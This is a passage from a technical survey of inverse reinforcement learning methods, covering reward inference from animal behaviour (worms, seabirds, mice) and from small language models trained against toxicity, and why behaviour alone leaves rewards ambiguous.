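The method, called GenPQR, estimates log π with a standard classifier that predicts the agent's action from the state. It then solves the linear equation with a series of standard regressions and computes the reward from the formula. It doesn't need to find a best policy. However, logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. If the classifier gives a rare action a probability of 0.001 when the truth is 0.01, log π is wrong by 2.3.

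A mistake in the normalisation can do more damage. Suppose the elephant chooses at random between the two pools, γ is 0.9 and μ is "always stay". If the observer assumes that staying earns −0.693 at both pools, the method returns −0.693 for moving too. Raising the assumed reward for staying in the east by just 0.1 makes c equal to 1 there, which lowers the inferred reward for moving east by 0.9 and raises the reward for moving west by 1. An error in the reward for staying counts again on every later day, so the method multiplies it by up to 1/(1 − γ).

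An observer who only wants to compare policies in the original setting doesn't need the normalisation and can stop after training the classifier and use log π as the reward.

### Keeping the whole set

An observer can also refuse to choose. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, takes this approach to agents that choose the best option within a budget, such as a radar dividing its resources. Any increasing function of a utility leads to the same choices, so he considers a single estimate of little use and computes a set instead. The method comes from Afriat's work on consumers in the 1960s. Suppose an agent facing prices pᵢ buys the bundle bᵢ. Some utility that always increases with quantity explains the purchases if and only if there are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers mᵢ such that, for every pair of observations,

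uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + mᵢ pᵢ·(bⱼ − bᵢ).

The numbers uᵢ are possible utilities of the bundles, and a computer can check the inequalities by linear programming.

Unlike an unrestricted maximum entropy model, this one can fail to fit. Suppose an elephant has 12 hours a day to feed. On Monday, grass takes one hour per kilogram and bark takes two, and the elephant eats 2 kg of grass and 5 kg of bark. On Tuesday the times are reversed, and it eats 5 kg of grass and 2 kg of bark. Tuesday's meal would have taken 9 hours on Monday, so on Monday the elephant must have preferred Monday's meal. By the same reasoning, on Tuesday it must have preferred Tuesday's meal. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3m₂, which can't both hold, so no fixed utility that rises with the amount of each food explains both days.

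For agents that plan over many steps, the set contains every reward under which the observed policy is optimal. That is too strict if no agent in the data behaves optimally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let the observer set a limit ε for each agent on how far its average discounted reward may fall short of the best possible. The method keeps the rewards under which every agent stays within its limit. These conditions are all linear inequalities. The rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

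Suppose an elephant can choose only between a west pool and an east pool, with rewards ρ and 1 − ρ. It goes west 80% of the time, and the observer assumes that its average loss from choosing the worse pool is at most 0.1. If west is better, the elephant loses 0.2(2ρ − 1) on average, so ρ can be at most 0.75. If east is better, it loses 0.8(1 − 2ρ), so ρ must be at least 0.4375. A second elephant with the same rewards goes west 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05. Adding its choices raises the lower bound to 0.474 but doesn't change the upper bound. If the true ρ is 0.9, the first elephant's average loss is 0.16, so the limit of 0.1 wrongly excludes the true value.

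Adding an agent cannot enlarge the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that the set must shrink if the new agent spends a share α of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no earlier agent tried and its limit is below α/N, where N is the number of pairs already tried. The set previously included the reward that gives 1/N to each of those N pairs and zero to all others, because every earlier agent is optimal under it. The new agent falls short of optimal by α/N under this reward, which exceeds its limit, so this reward leaves the set. If earlier agents tried 20 pairs and the new agent spends 40% of its discounted time on pairs they did not try, the result applies only if its limit is below 0.02.

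The set can approach the set of rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if no agent comes near that policy. This requires agents whose limits are tight and whose failings differ enough to rule out each wrong reward. Kim and colleagues also constructed data on which their error bound can be made arbitrarily small, while the errors of a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the agents both stay above a fixed size.

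The set always contains a reward under which all actions are equally good. The observer has to choose one reward from the set to train a new agent, and a solver may return this useless one. Kim and colleagues therefore add further restrictions that favour rewards that separate the observed behaviour from worse behaviour.

### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every step, even more rewards fit the agent's behaviour. Shehab and colleagues choose the one that changes least often. They study entropy-regularised agents with a known deadline, such as one that explores, then looks for water and finally goes home.

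Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch of time that a single constant reward can explain, starts a new stretch where that fails, and continues to the beginning. Going as far back as possible each time gives the fewest changes. This works because the agent's values at the end of a stretch do not affect whether a constant reward can explain it. Adding the same shaping potential at every step turns one set of end values into any other and keeps the reward constant. (The printed proof changes the reward on the last step only, which would make it vary, but shaping repairs the argument.)

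The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 cells with five actions, 50 time steps and five changes of reward. With the agent's exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from tracks, it needed an enormous number of them:

| Tracks | Changes found (average of 10 rewards) | Agreement with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
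| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would score about 0. Eight million tracks contain 400 million actions. With less data, the algorithm allows for larger errors in the policy, so it can explain the policy with fewer changes in the agent's wants. An observer with a realistic number of tracks would therefore conclude that those wants were steadier than they really were.

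A second method assumes that the changing rewards are mixtures of a few unknown features, and looks for a solution that uses as few features as possible. Shehab and colleagues used it to learn rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, then predicted behaviour in two altered grids. In the grid with blocked passages, the true agent's trajectories had a log-likelihood of −1.252 under the learned rewards, close to the −1.250 under the true reward. A maximum entropy method with a constant reward scored −1.324, and an earlier method for changing rewards scored −1.355. Assuming that the agent would keep its old policy scored −1.285, better than both of these methods. In the other grid, where some cells were hard to leave, this assumption predicted better than the constant reward but not better than the earlier method for changing rewards. A reward learned with the wrong tie-break can therefore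 predict behaviour in a new setting less well than assuming the agent keeps its old policy.

### Langevin IRL

The remaining two methods bring back the particle on a slope. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, study agents that are still learning. Each agent has a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the settings of its policy, and improves them by small noisy steps up the slope of its expected reward R(θ):

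θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ε gₖ,

where gₖ is a noisy estimate of ∇R(θₖ) and ε is the step size. This is the first-order rule in discrete time, with R in place of φ. Many agents take turns, each starting from a random point and running for a limited time.

The observer sees the steps and moves a particle α of its own:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + ½ [K(θₖ − αₖ)/p(αₖ)] (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) + √μ wₖ.

K is a narrow bell curve that gives little weight to agents far from α, p is the density of the agents' starting points, μ is the observer's own step size, and wₖ is random noise that the observer adds. Dividing by p corrects for more agents passing through some regions than others. In the limit of small steps and a narrow K, the particle's long-run density is proportional to exp(βR), with β = ε/μ. The observer reads R off the logarithm of a histogram of α.

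This is the formula used to turn an animal's density map into a utility map, except that here the observer adds the noise and so knows its strength. The agents' step size ε is still unknown, so the scale of R is undetermined, as is an additive constant.

No shaping ambiguity remains, because the observer sees slopes of R itself. However, R(θ) is the expected total reward of a policy with parameters θ, so it ranks policies but does not identify which states the agent finds rewarding. The observer also has to watch the agents while they are learning, and from many starting points, because agents that have all reached the maximum of R provide no information about the slopes below it.

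The method works poorly when θ has many components. One of Krishnamurthy and Yin's examples has 124. If K is a normal curve and an agent differs from α by one standard deviation in each component, the agent's weight is exp(−62), or about 10⁻²⁷, times that of an agent at α, so agents would hardly ever affect α. A variant collects many gradients before each move of α and averages them with weights that add up to 1, and it also doesn't need p.

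### Fokker-Planck IRL

Most IRL methods need the transition probabilities before they can estimate a reward. Huang, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *FP-IRL*, infer both from tracks by treating the agent as a particle in a potential. The particle's position is the state and the action together, x = (s,a), and it moves downhill with noise:

dx = −∇ψ dt + √(2/β) dB.

The Fokker-Planck equation, after which the method is named, describes how the density p(x,t) of many such particles changes:

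∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇ψ) + β⁻¹∇²p.

The method rests on a conjecture, that the potential is minus the agent's action value,

ψ(s,a) = −Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The rest takes four steps:

1. Estimate the density of states and actions at each time, and find the ψ and β that make the Fokker-Planck equation fit.
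2. Compute the transition probabilities from the particle's equation of motion.
3. Set the policy to π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)).
4. Subtract the discounted future value from Q to get the reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)].

An observed policy normally does not determine the value function. Under the conjecture, the potential does, so each γ gives exactly one reward, up to a constant.

Huang and colleagues give two arguments for the conjecture. First, the density in the Fokker-Planck equation always moves towards lower free energy (the average of ψ minus β⁻¹ times the entropy), and they argue that a population of agents likewise moves towards higher expected value. Second, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−βψ), so if ψ = −Q, the probability of each action in a given state is proportional to exp(βQ), which is a standard model of a noisy agent.

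The first argument does not hold for all planners. Along an optimal path with deterministic moves, V(s) = r + γV(s′), so value rises only if the reward r is less than (1 − γ)V(s). For example, an elephant that eats the last fruit on a tree acts optimally even though it moves from a high-value state to a low-value one.

The particle picture and the policy formula also conflict on short timescales. A particle's action coordinate changes gradually, so its next action is close to its last one. Under the policy formula, the agent draws each new action from a distribution that depends only on the state. A related version of the conjecture does hold for an agent that chooses its velocity at a quadratic cost, where φ is exactly the value function. But in that case only the position moves like a particle, and the action is the slope of φ.

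For the synthetic test, Huang and colleagues chose a Q with two state and two action dimensions and used the conjecture to derive the transitions, policy and reward from it. They then gave the program the resulting densities at each time. As they refined the mesh from 5 to 17 points per dimension, the error in the inferred Q fell, and at the finest setting the inferred reward closely resembled the true one. The predicted densities approached the true ones in the long run but were less accurate early on. Because the test problem was built from the conjecture, the results show that the program can find ψ, but not whether ψ is minus the action value of any real agent. The exact densities also made the task easier than working from tracks. A mesh of 17 points per dimension has about 83,500 points in four dimensions, and the memory and data required grow steeply with each added dimension.

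The cell data came from a laboratory experiment on 1,332 breast cancer cells over 361 time steps. CXCL12, a chemical that attracts the cells, was more concentrated towards the left. Huang and colleagues took a cell's horizontal and vertical velocity as its state and the activity of two signalling proteins, ERK and Akt, as its action. The program inferred a high reward for moving left quickly, and a policy of low Akt activity while doing so. It also inferred high rewards for some vertical movement, which the experiment's set-up doesn't explain.

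The leftward reward agrees with what the researchers already knew, but so would the cells' average velocity, which can be calculated without a reward. They reported no predictions for cells left out of the fit or for a different gradient. The data contain at most 481,000 readings, or about six for each point of the finest synthetic mesh. The method also uses a periodic potential, which joins the two ends of each scale. The fastest leftward and rightward velocities must therefore have the same Q, which is awkward because the main finding is about fast leftward movement.

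Researchers also have to choose what counts as a cell's action. A later account of the work, *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models*, describes the actions as changes in Akt and ERK signalling, whereas the 2023 paper uses their levels. The two definitions give different particles, and therefore different potentials and rewards. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Huang and colleagues still call the equivalence a conjecture. They report recovering rewards accurately on synthetic problems and on a modified Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

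## What has been recovered from animals and language models

Nobody knows the true reward function of a worm, a seabird or a mouse, so researchers who apply IRL to animals have to judge the inferred reward indirectly, usually by how well it predicts behaviour left out of the fit. With language models trained on a known reward, they can compare the inferred reward with the true one more directly.

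### Worms on a temperature gradient

The worm *C. elegans* seeks the temperature at which it grew up if it had food there, and avoids that temperature if it starved there. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to find out how. They put 80 to 150 worms raised at 20°C on an agar plate with a temperature gradient and tracked them for an hour. They used three gradients: 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C. Fed worms gathered around 20°C whether that was at the warm end, in the middle or at the cold end, so they were attracted to the temperature rather than to a part of the plate.

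A worm cannot tell where it is on the plate, so the researchers took its state to be the temperature T and the rate dT at which that temperature is changing. Their behavioural model has no separate actions. A worm that makes no effort carries on in roughly the same direction, moving from state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s). These are its "passive dynamics". The worm can change the probabilities at a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new ones and the passive ones. Its best policy is then

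π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)),

where v is the value function. The researchers looked for the v that made the observed movements most likely, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. The reward follows from v:

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)).

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. At other temperatures, it was higher when the temperature was moving towards 20°C than when it was moving away. It was also fairly high at other steady temperatures, which fits the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and it did not depend on whether the temperature was moving towards 20°C or away from it.

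Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result for fed worms in several ways. They divided the data into nine parts and used eight to predict the ninth. A model with both T and dT predicted the worms' next state better than one with T alone. Simulated worms that followed the inferred policy gathered around 20°C from three different starting temperatures. The researchers also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times while keeping their smoothness, and the main features of the value function were much weaker in the shuffled data.

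These checks support the inferred policy, but the inferred reward also depends on the assumed passive dynamics. Suppose the worm's passive transition probabilities are actually proportional to p(s′|s)exp(g(s′)) for some function g. The value function v − g then produces the same policy. If g equals v, the value and the reward are zero everywhere, and the worm drifts to 20°C without preferring it. Both explanations give every movement the same probability, so held-out data cannot distinguish them.

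The researchers also studied worms without AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature. These worms moved toward colder areas, and their inferred value rose as the temperature fell. As with the shearwaters that could not smell, a change in what the animals could sense appeared as a change in what they valued. The researchers fitted a new value function to these worms, but they could instead have kept the fed worms' reward, removed dT from the state and predicted how the worms would move. That prediction would probably have failed, because a preference for 20°C gives a worm no obvious reason to go somewhere colder.

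### Filling gaps in seabird tracks

*Can AI predict animal movements?* (Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2018) used IRL to fill the gaps left in animal tracks when an animal moves out of sight or a recorder fails. The inferred rewards also showed which features of the environment shearwaters prefer and how the route preferences of males and females differ, as Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*.

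In a follow-up, *Improved Activity Forecasting*, Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from 43 seabird tracks and tested it on 10 others. Their method was faster than earlier ones and its reconstructions were closer to the real tracks. They measured closeness with the modified Hausdorff distance, which is based on the average distance from each point on one track to the nearest point on the other.

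Filling gaps in this way helps ecologists with incomplete records, but it is a weak test of the reward. The observer already knows where the bird was before and after the gap, which narrows down the route if the bird flies fairly straight. If the length of the gap is also known, a shaped reward fills it in exactly as the original does, even though the two rewards may suggest very different preferences. This is because every possible route has the same start and end, so shaping changes the total reward of each by the same amount.

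### Thirsty mice in a maze

Rosenberg and colleagues recorded mice for seven hours in a dark labyrinth that branches like a tree and has 127 nodes. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at the end of one branch gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not thirsty and had no access to the port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled the reward at node s and time t as

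rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ(t) uₖ(s),

where each map uₖ gives a number to every node and its weight αₖ changes slowly during a trip. They assumed that the mice choose with some randomness and that more rewarding plans are more likely. From 200 similar trips by thirsty mice, they inferred one map that peaked at the water port and another that peaked at the entrance, which they call home. Water was more rewarding at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The mice that were not thirsty also had a home map, but their other map rewarded many places in the maze and made home unattractive. The researchers called it "explore". For both groups, the changing rewards predicted held-out trips much better than a fixed reward.

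The comparison between the groups is informative because the experimenters controlled thirst. As expected, the port's node stood out in the rewards recovered from the thirsty mice but not in those recovered from the others. However, counting visits to the port would probably have shown the same difference. The thirsty mice's maps would also have predicted the other group's behavior poorly. The other mice entered the maze even though, without the water map, mainly the home map is left, which gives a mouse little reason to enter.

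A mouse may switch from water to home without any change in what it wants. After drinking, it can get no more water for 90 seconds, so it has a reason to leave even if it wants water as much as before. The model's state does not include the time since the last drink, so the model can fit the departure only by changing the reward.

Ke and colleagues address part of this problem with a model called SWIRL. In the model, the mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward, and its chance of switching depends on where it is. The reward can also depend on the previous node. They used 238 recordings of 500 steps each, without selecting similar trips, and inferred three modes: water, home and explore. In explore mode, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. These values make sense if the port has just run dry.

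Both kinds of dependence on the past improved the predictions for held-out recordings. Extending the model's memory to three or four nodes improved them further, though it barely changed which mode the model assigned to each step. Ke and colleagues also simulated an agent whose reward depended on its previous location, and only the full model recovered that reward accurately. The simulated agent satisfied the model's assumptions, so this test could not show whether real mice do. The last few nodes visited are also a poor measure of whether 90 seconds have passed.

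*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) fitted a different model, PRISM, to the same recordings. In PRISM, a recurrent neural network summarises the whole trip so far and weights each of three "intentions". Rewards depend on the current node and action in PRISM, but on the current and previous nodes in SWIRL. PRISM assumes that mice plan as if they will make no more mistakes, while SWIRL assumes that they allow for their own future randomness. Both models produced water, home and explore modes. PRISM had a better average log-likelihood on held-out data (−0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL). If these are natural logarithms per step, the typical probability of the mice's actual choices was 52% under PRISM and 48% under SWIRL.

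PRISM's better score does not show that its rewards are closer to the truth, because the rule for switching between them changed too. The comparison may also be unfair, because in the maze PRISM's network receives the mouse's current action as input. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention under which it turns left 90% of the time and another under which it turns right 90% of the time. When the mouse turns left, a network that receives this action can put all the weight on the first intention, so the model gives the turn a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. If Sheng and colleagues used these weights to score held-out steps, some of PRISM's advantage may come from giving the network the action that the model was supposed to predict.

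The simulated test of PRISM is more informative about the rewards. The agent heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. An earlier method, in which switching has no memory, predicted held-out behaviour almost as well as PRISM. But when the agent had given up, a policy based on the earlier method's inferred reward scored lower on the true reward than one based on PRISM's. Two models can therefore predict behaviour about equally well even if one infers the reward less accurately.

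### Comparing rewards with dopamine

Brain recordings offer a check that does not depend on behaviour. Ke et al. and Wu et al. both used recordings of mice in an empty arena without food or water. A sensor in part of the mice's brains measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Software had divided the mice's behaviour into short units such as grooming and sniffing, and both groups treated the current unit as the state and the next as the action.

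Ke and colleagues inferred five modes, whose rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.04, 0.18, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48. Wu and colleagues inferred reward distributions whose averages had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, which accounts for roughly 9% of its variation. These distributions also resembled those of dopamine more closely than the results of Bayesian IRL did. But Wu and colleagues chose a skewed family of distributions partly because earlier work had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so some of the resemblance came from that choice.

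What these correlations mean depends on what dopamine represents. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects the reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is the reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the value function V. If dopamine carries this signal, even the true reward might correlate poorly with it, and the best match would be a shaped version of the reward. Ke and colleagues used nine units of behaviour, so shaping can change each mode's reward in nine independent ways without affecting the mode's policy. Most of these changes would alter the correlation.

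Dopamine could still help an observer choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, provided the observer knows how the signal relates to reward. Wu and colleagues do not claim their method recovers a unique true reward.

### Language models trained on a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. The reward for each reply was the negative of a classifier's toxicity score. Training also penalised large changes in the models' behaviour.

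The researchers then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. They represented a text o by a list of numbers h(o), taken from inside the language model, and looked for a reward of the form

R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b.

They chose w and b so that non-toxic replies from the trained model scored higher than toxic replies from the original model. The loss gave pairs ranked incorrectly twice the weight of pairs ranked correctly.

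On test sentences labelled as toxic or non-toxic, the recovered reward was right 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Both figures were slightly better than those of the reward used in training, so the recovered reward cannot be an exact copy of it. The test shows that the recovered reward detects toxicity, but not how closely it matches the training reward. In a simpler experiment, with sentences such as "The (person) is (adjective)", the researchers compared the two rewards directly. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order.

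The choice of examples also made the task much easier. If every pair contains a toxic text and a non-toxic one, the method can learn to detect toxicity even if training had little effect on the language model. One result suggests that the model's outputs did matter, however. When the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model was right only about half the time.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models, and measured how likely each model was to produce toxic text:

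| Model | Before training | Trained on the known reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered rewards worked about as well as the known one. The larger model's recovered reward was the more accurate of the two, even though training had barely changed that model. This suggests that the accuracy depends more on how well the model's internal representations distinguish toxic text than on what the model learned from the reward.

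Many different reward functions did almost equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the smaller model's reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and compared eight that detected toxicity well. Some heavily penalized toxic text, while others heavily rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it could reflect differences between people's preferences. But the versions came from successive rounds of fitting to the same data, so their variety is weak evidence of such differences.

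An observer who can calculate the probability of each reply has a more direct method. If training fully maximises the reward R minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model π₀, the trained model is

π(o) ∝ π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β).

This has the same form as the worms' policy, with the original model in place of the passive dynamics, but here the observer can calculate π₀ rather than assume it. The reward is therefore R(o) = β log(π(o)/π₀(o)), plus a constant for each prompt. If the percentages in the table are the chances of a toxic reply, and all toxic replies are equally bad, the change in the odds implies that a toxic reply lowers the reward by 0.68β for the smaller model and by only 0.08β for the larger one.

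This calculation gives the reward for which the trained model is optimal, and that may differ from the reward used in training. If a model learned to avoid toxicity by giving short, bland replies, the formula would assign a high reward to blandness, even though the classifier never measured blandness.

### Which checks bear on the true reward

Some of these checks can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original setting, while others test only the fit.

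| Check | Example | Can it distinguish such rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out behaviour in the same setting | Worms, mice | No |
| Fit a new reward after an intervention | Starved worms, mice that were not thirsty | No |
| Predict behaviour in a new setting | None of the animal studies above | Yes, if the rewards lead to different predictions |
| Compare with a brain signal | Dopamine in mice | Yes, if its relation to reward is known |
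| Compare with a known reward | Simulated agents, language models | Yes, if the agent pursues that reward |

Held-out behaviour is still useful for rejecting bad models. For example, it showed that a fixed reward described the mice's behaviour poorly. Fitting a new reward after an intervention shows whether the method responds to a change in motivation, but a new reward can be fitted to almost any change in behaviour. Predicting the behaviour before the intervention is a stricter test because the prediction can be wrong.

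The labyrinth would be a good place for such a test. Its branches do not rejoin, so there is only one direct route from the entrance to the water. Experimenters could open a shortcut between two branches. A thirsty mouse that had found the shortcut would be expected to use it if the reward were for drinking, but not if the reward were for each turn on the old route, like the usual-route reward in the corridor.

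An inferred reward must be compared with a known one step by step, because very different rewards can give similar totals. In a simulated running robot, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between average totals under the inferred and true rewards. But shaping hardly affects how long-run totals from the same starting state compare, so the correlation could be high even if the inferred reward for each step were quite different from the true one.

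The reward that best matches a language model's training reward may not be the one that best predicts its behaviour. Suppose a classifier penalises all cruelty, but a model trained on it learns only to avoid rude words. A reward that matches the classifier would wrongly predict that the model avoids polite cruelty. A reward that penalises only rude words matches the classifier less well, but would correctly predict that the model writes a politely cruel letter when asked.

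## When the assumed link between wants and behaviour is wrong

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show that an observer who assumes people are noisily optimal cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

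Every method of inferring an objective needs a model of how the agent's objective produces its behaviour. The Newtonian rule ẍ = ∇φ and "noisily optimal" behaviour are two such models, and neither is exactly true of any animal or person. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. An observer therefore has to work with a model that is unknown or somewhat false.

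### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about how the agent plans. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, which is another name for a behavioural model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's policy π is the result of applying a planner p to a reward R, so π = p(R).
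2. Watching the agent can reveal π at best. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer perfect knowledge of it, in every situation.
3. For any reward at all, some planner gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward is.
4. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not pick out the true pair, because some absurd pairs are about as simple or simpler.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from observation.

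In the corridor with water at C, at least four pairs explain why the elephant walks from A to C and stays there:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best plan | 1 at the water | The elephant wants water |
| Choose the worst plan | −1 at the water | The elephant hates water and always acts against its own interests |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action on the usual route | The elephant likes each step for its own sake |
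| Follow the usual route whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The elephant wants nothing |

Changing the environment does not help distinguish between the first two explanations. When the farmer puts up the fence and opens a new path, an elephant that wants water takes the path because it is worth 8.1. An elephant that hates water and chooses the worst plan also takes the path, because it values the path at −8.1 and waiting at the fence at 0. Natural selection doesn't help either, since both elephants drink and survive equally well.

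The difference matters when somebody acts on the inferred reward. A ranger who wanted to help would dig a new waterhole for one elephant and fill in the old one for the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the elephant's policy has 10,000 bits. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can have a program much shorter than 10,000 bits. The pair "follow the usual route, zero reward" needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so it is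 close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward also takes only a short instruction, so the elephant that hates water is about as simple as the one that wants it.

They also argue that the true pair for a human is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify where people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would need to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine which ones are.

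This part of the argument is a conjecture. For an agent that plans perfectly, the shortest description of its policy may well be its reward plus an instruction to plan, which would make the true pair about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not single out the true pair, and the pair with reversed signs is about as simple as the true one in every case. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring basic operations, such as changing a sign, to have short programs.

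### Towards the water or away from the lions

The force models allow the same reversal. A track gives only the ratio of φ to the agent's mass m, so changing m from 1 to −1 and flipping the sign of φ fits the track equally well. Every peak of φ becomes a trough, and the model then describes an elephant that accelerates towards the places it dislikes. Assuming that m is positive rules out this reversal, just as assuming that a planner is roughly rational does in inverse reinforcement learning.

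An observer can confuse attraction with fear even when the force law is right. Suppose lions are resting at x = 0 and a waterhole is at x = 10 km. An elephant starts near the lions and walks towards the water at a speed of k(10 − x), slowing as it approaches. Under the first-order rule, attraction to the water, with φ = −½k(10 − x)², explains this walk. A fear of the lions that weakens steadily with distance and disappears at 10 km gives the same φ on this stretch.

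Removing the lions could separate these two explanations. If an elephant starting from the same place still walks to the water, fear of the lions does not explain the walk. The observer still could not infer the sign of m, because an elephant that hates water and approaches what it hates would also walk there.

### Learning how an agent errs

One approach is to assume the agent is close to rational, and another is to watch it on some tasks where the observer already knows its reward. Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated agents in grids of 196 cells, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the odds of slipping, or discounted the future in a way that made them give in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version, which made 12 types in all.

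The researchers used a neural network as the planner. In the version with known rewards, they trained it on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan collected. They also tested how often each planner and reward together predicted the agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

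| Method | Score, average of 12 agents | Score, optimal agent | Score, noisily optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61% |
| Assume a noisily optimal agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 64% |
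| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72% |
| Exact optimal planner, no neural network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 26% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which greatly reduced its scores. For the optimal agent, using an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the agents' biases.

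The method that assumed nothing about rationality predicted the optimal agent's moves best but inferred a nearly worthless reward. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together fit behaviour very well. The exact planner inferred the best reward for that agent but made the worst predictions. An observer who chose a method by its prediction score would therefore have chosen the one that inferred the worst reward. All the prediction scores are lowered by the fact that several moves are often equally good in these grids.

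*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using many tasks with known rewards. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, a version of this method came close to the maximum score for every type of agent. In one test with a simulated robot arm, the arm only reached towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A new robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress.

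The network could learn even from an arm that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the goal could still be inferred from the error. Known rewards therefore remove the ambiguity between an agent that pursues R and one that works against −R. But the method needs many known rewards. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. On a version of the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, cutting the number of tasks to 80 reduced average progress from 78% to 50%. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere a robot might go, the method sometimes inferred high rewards for the wrong places.

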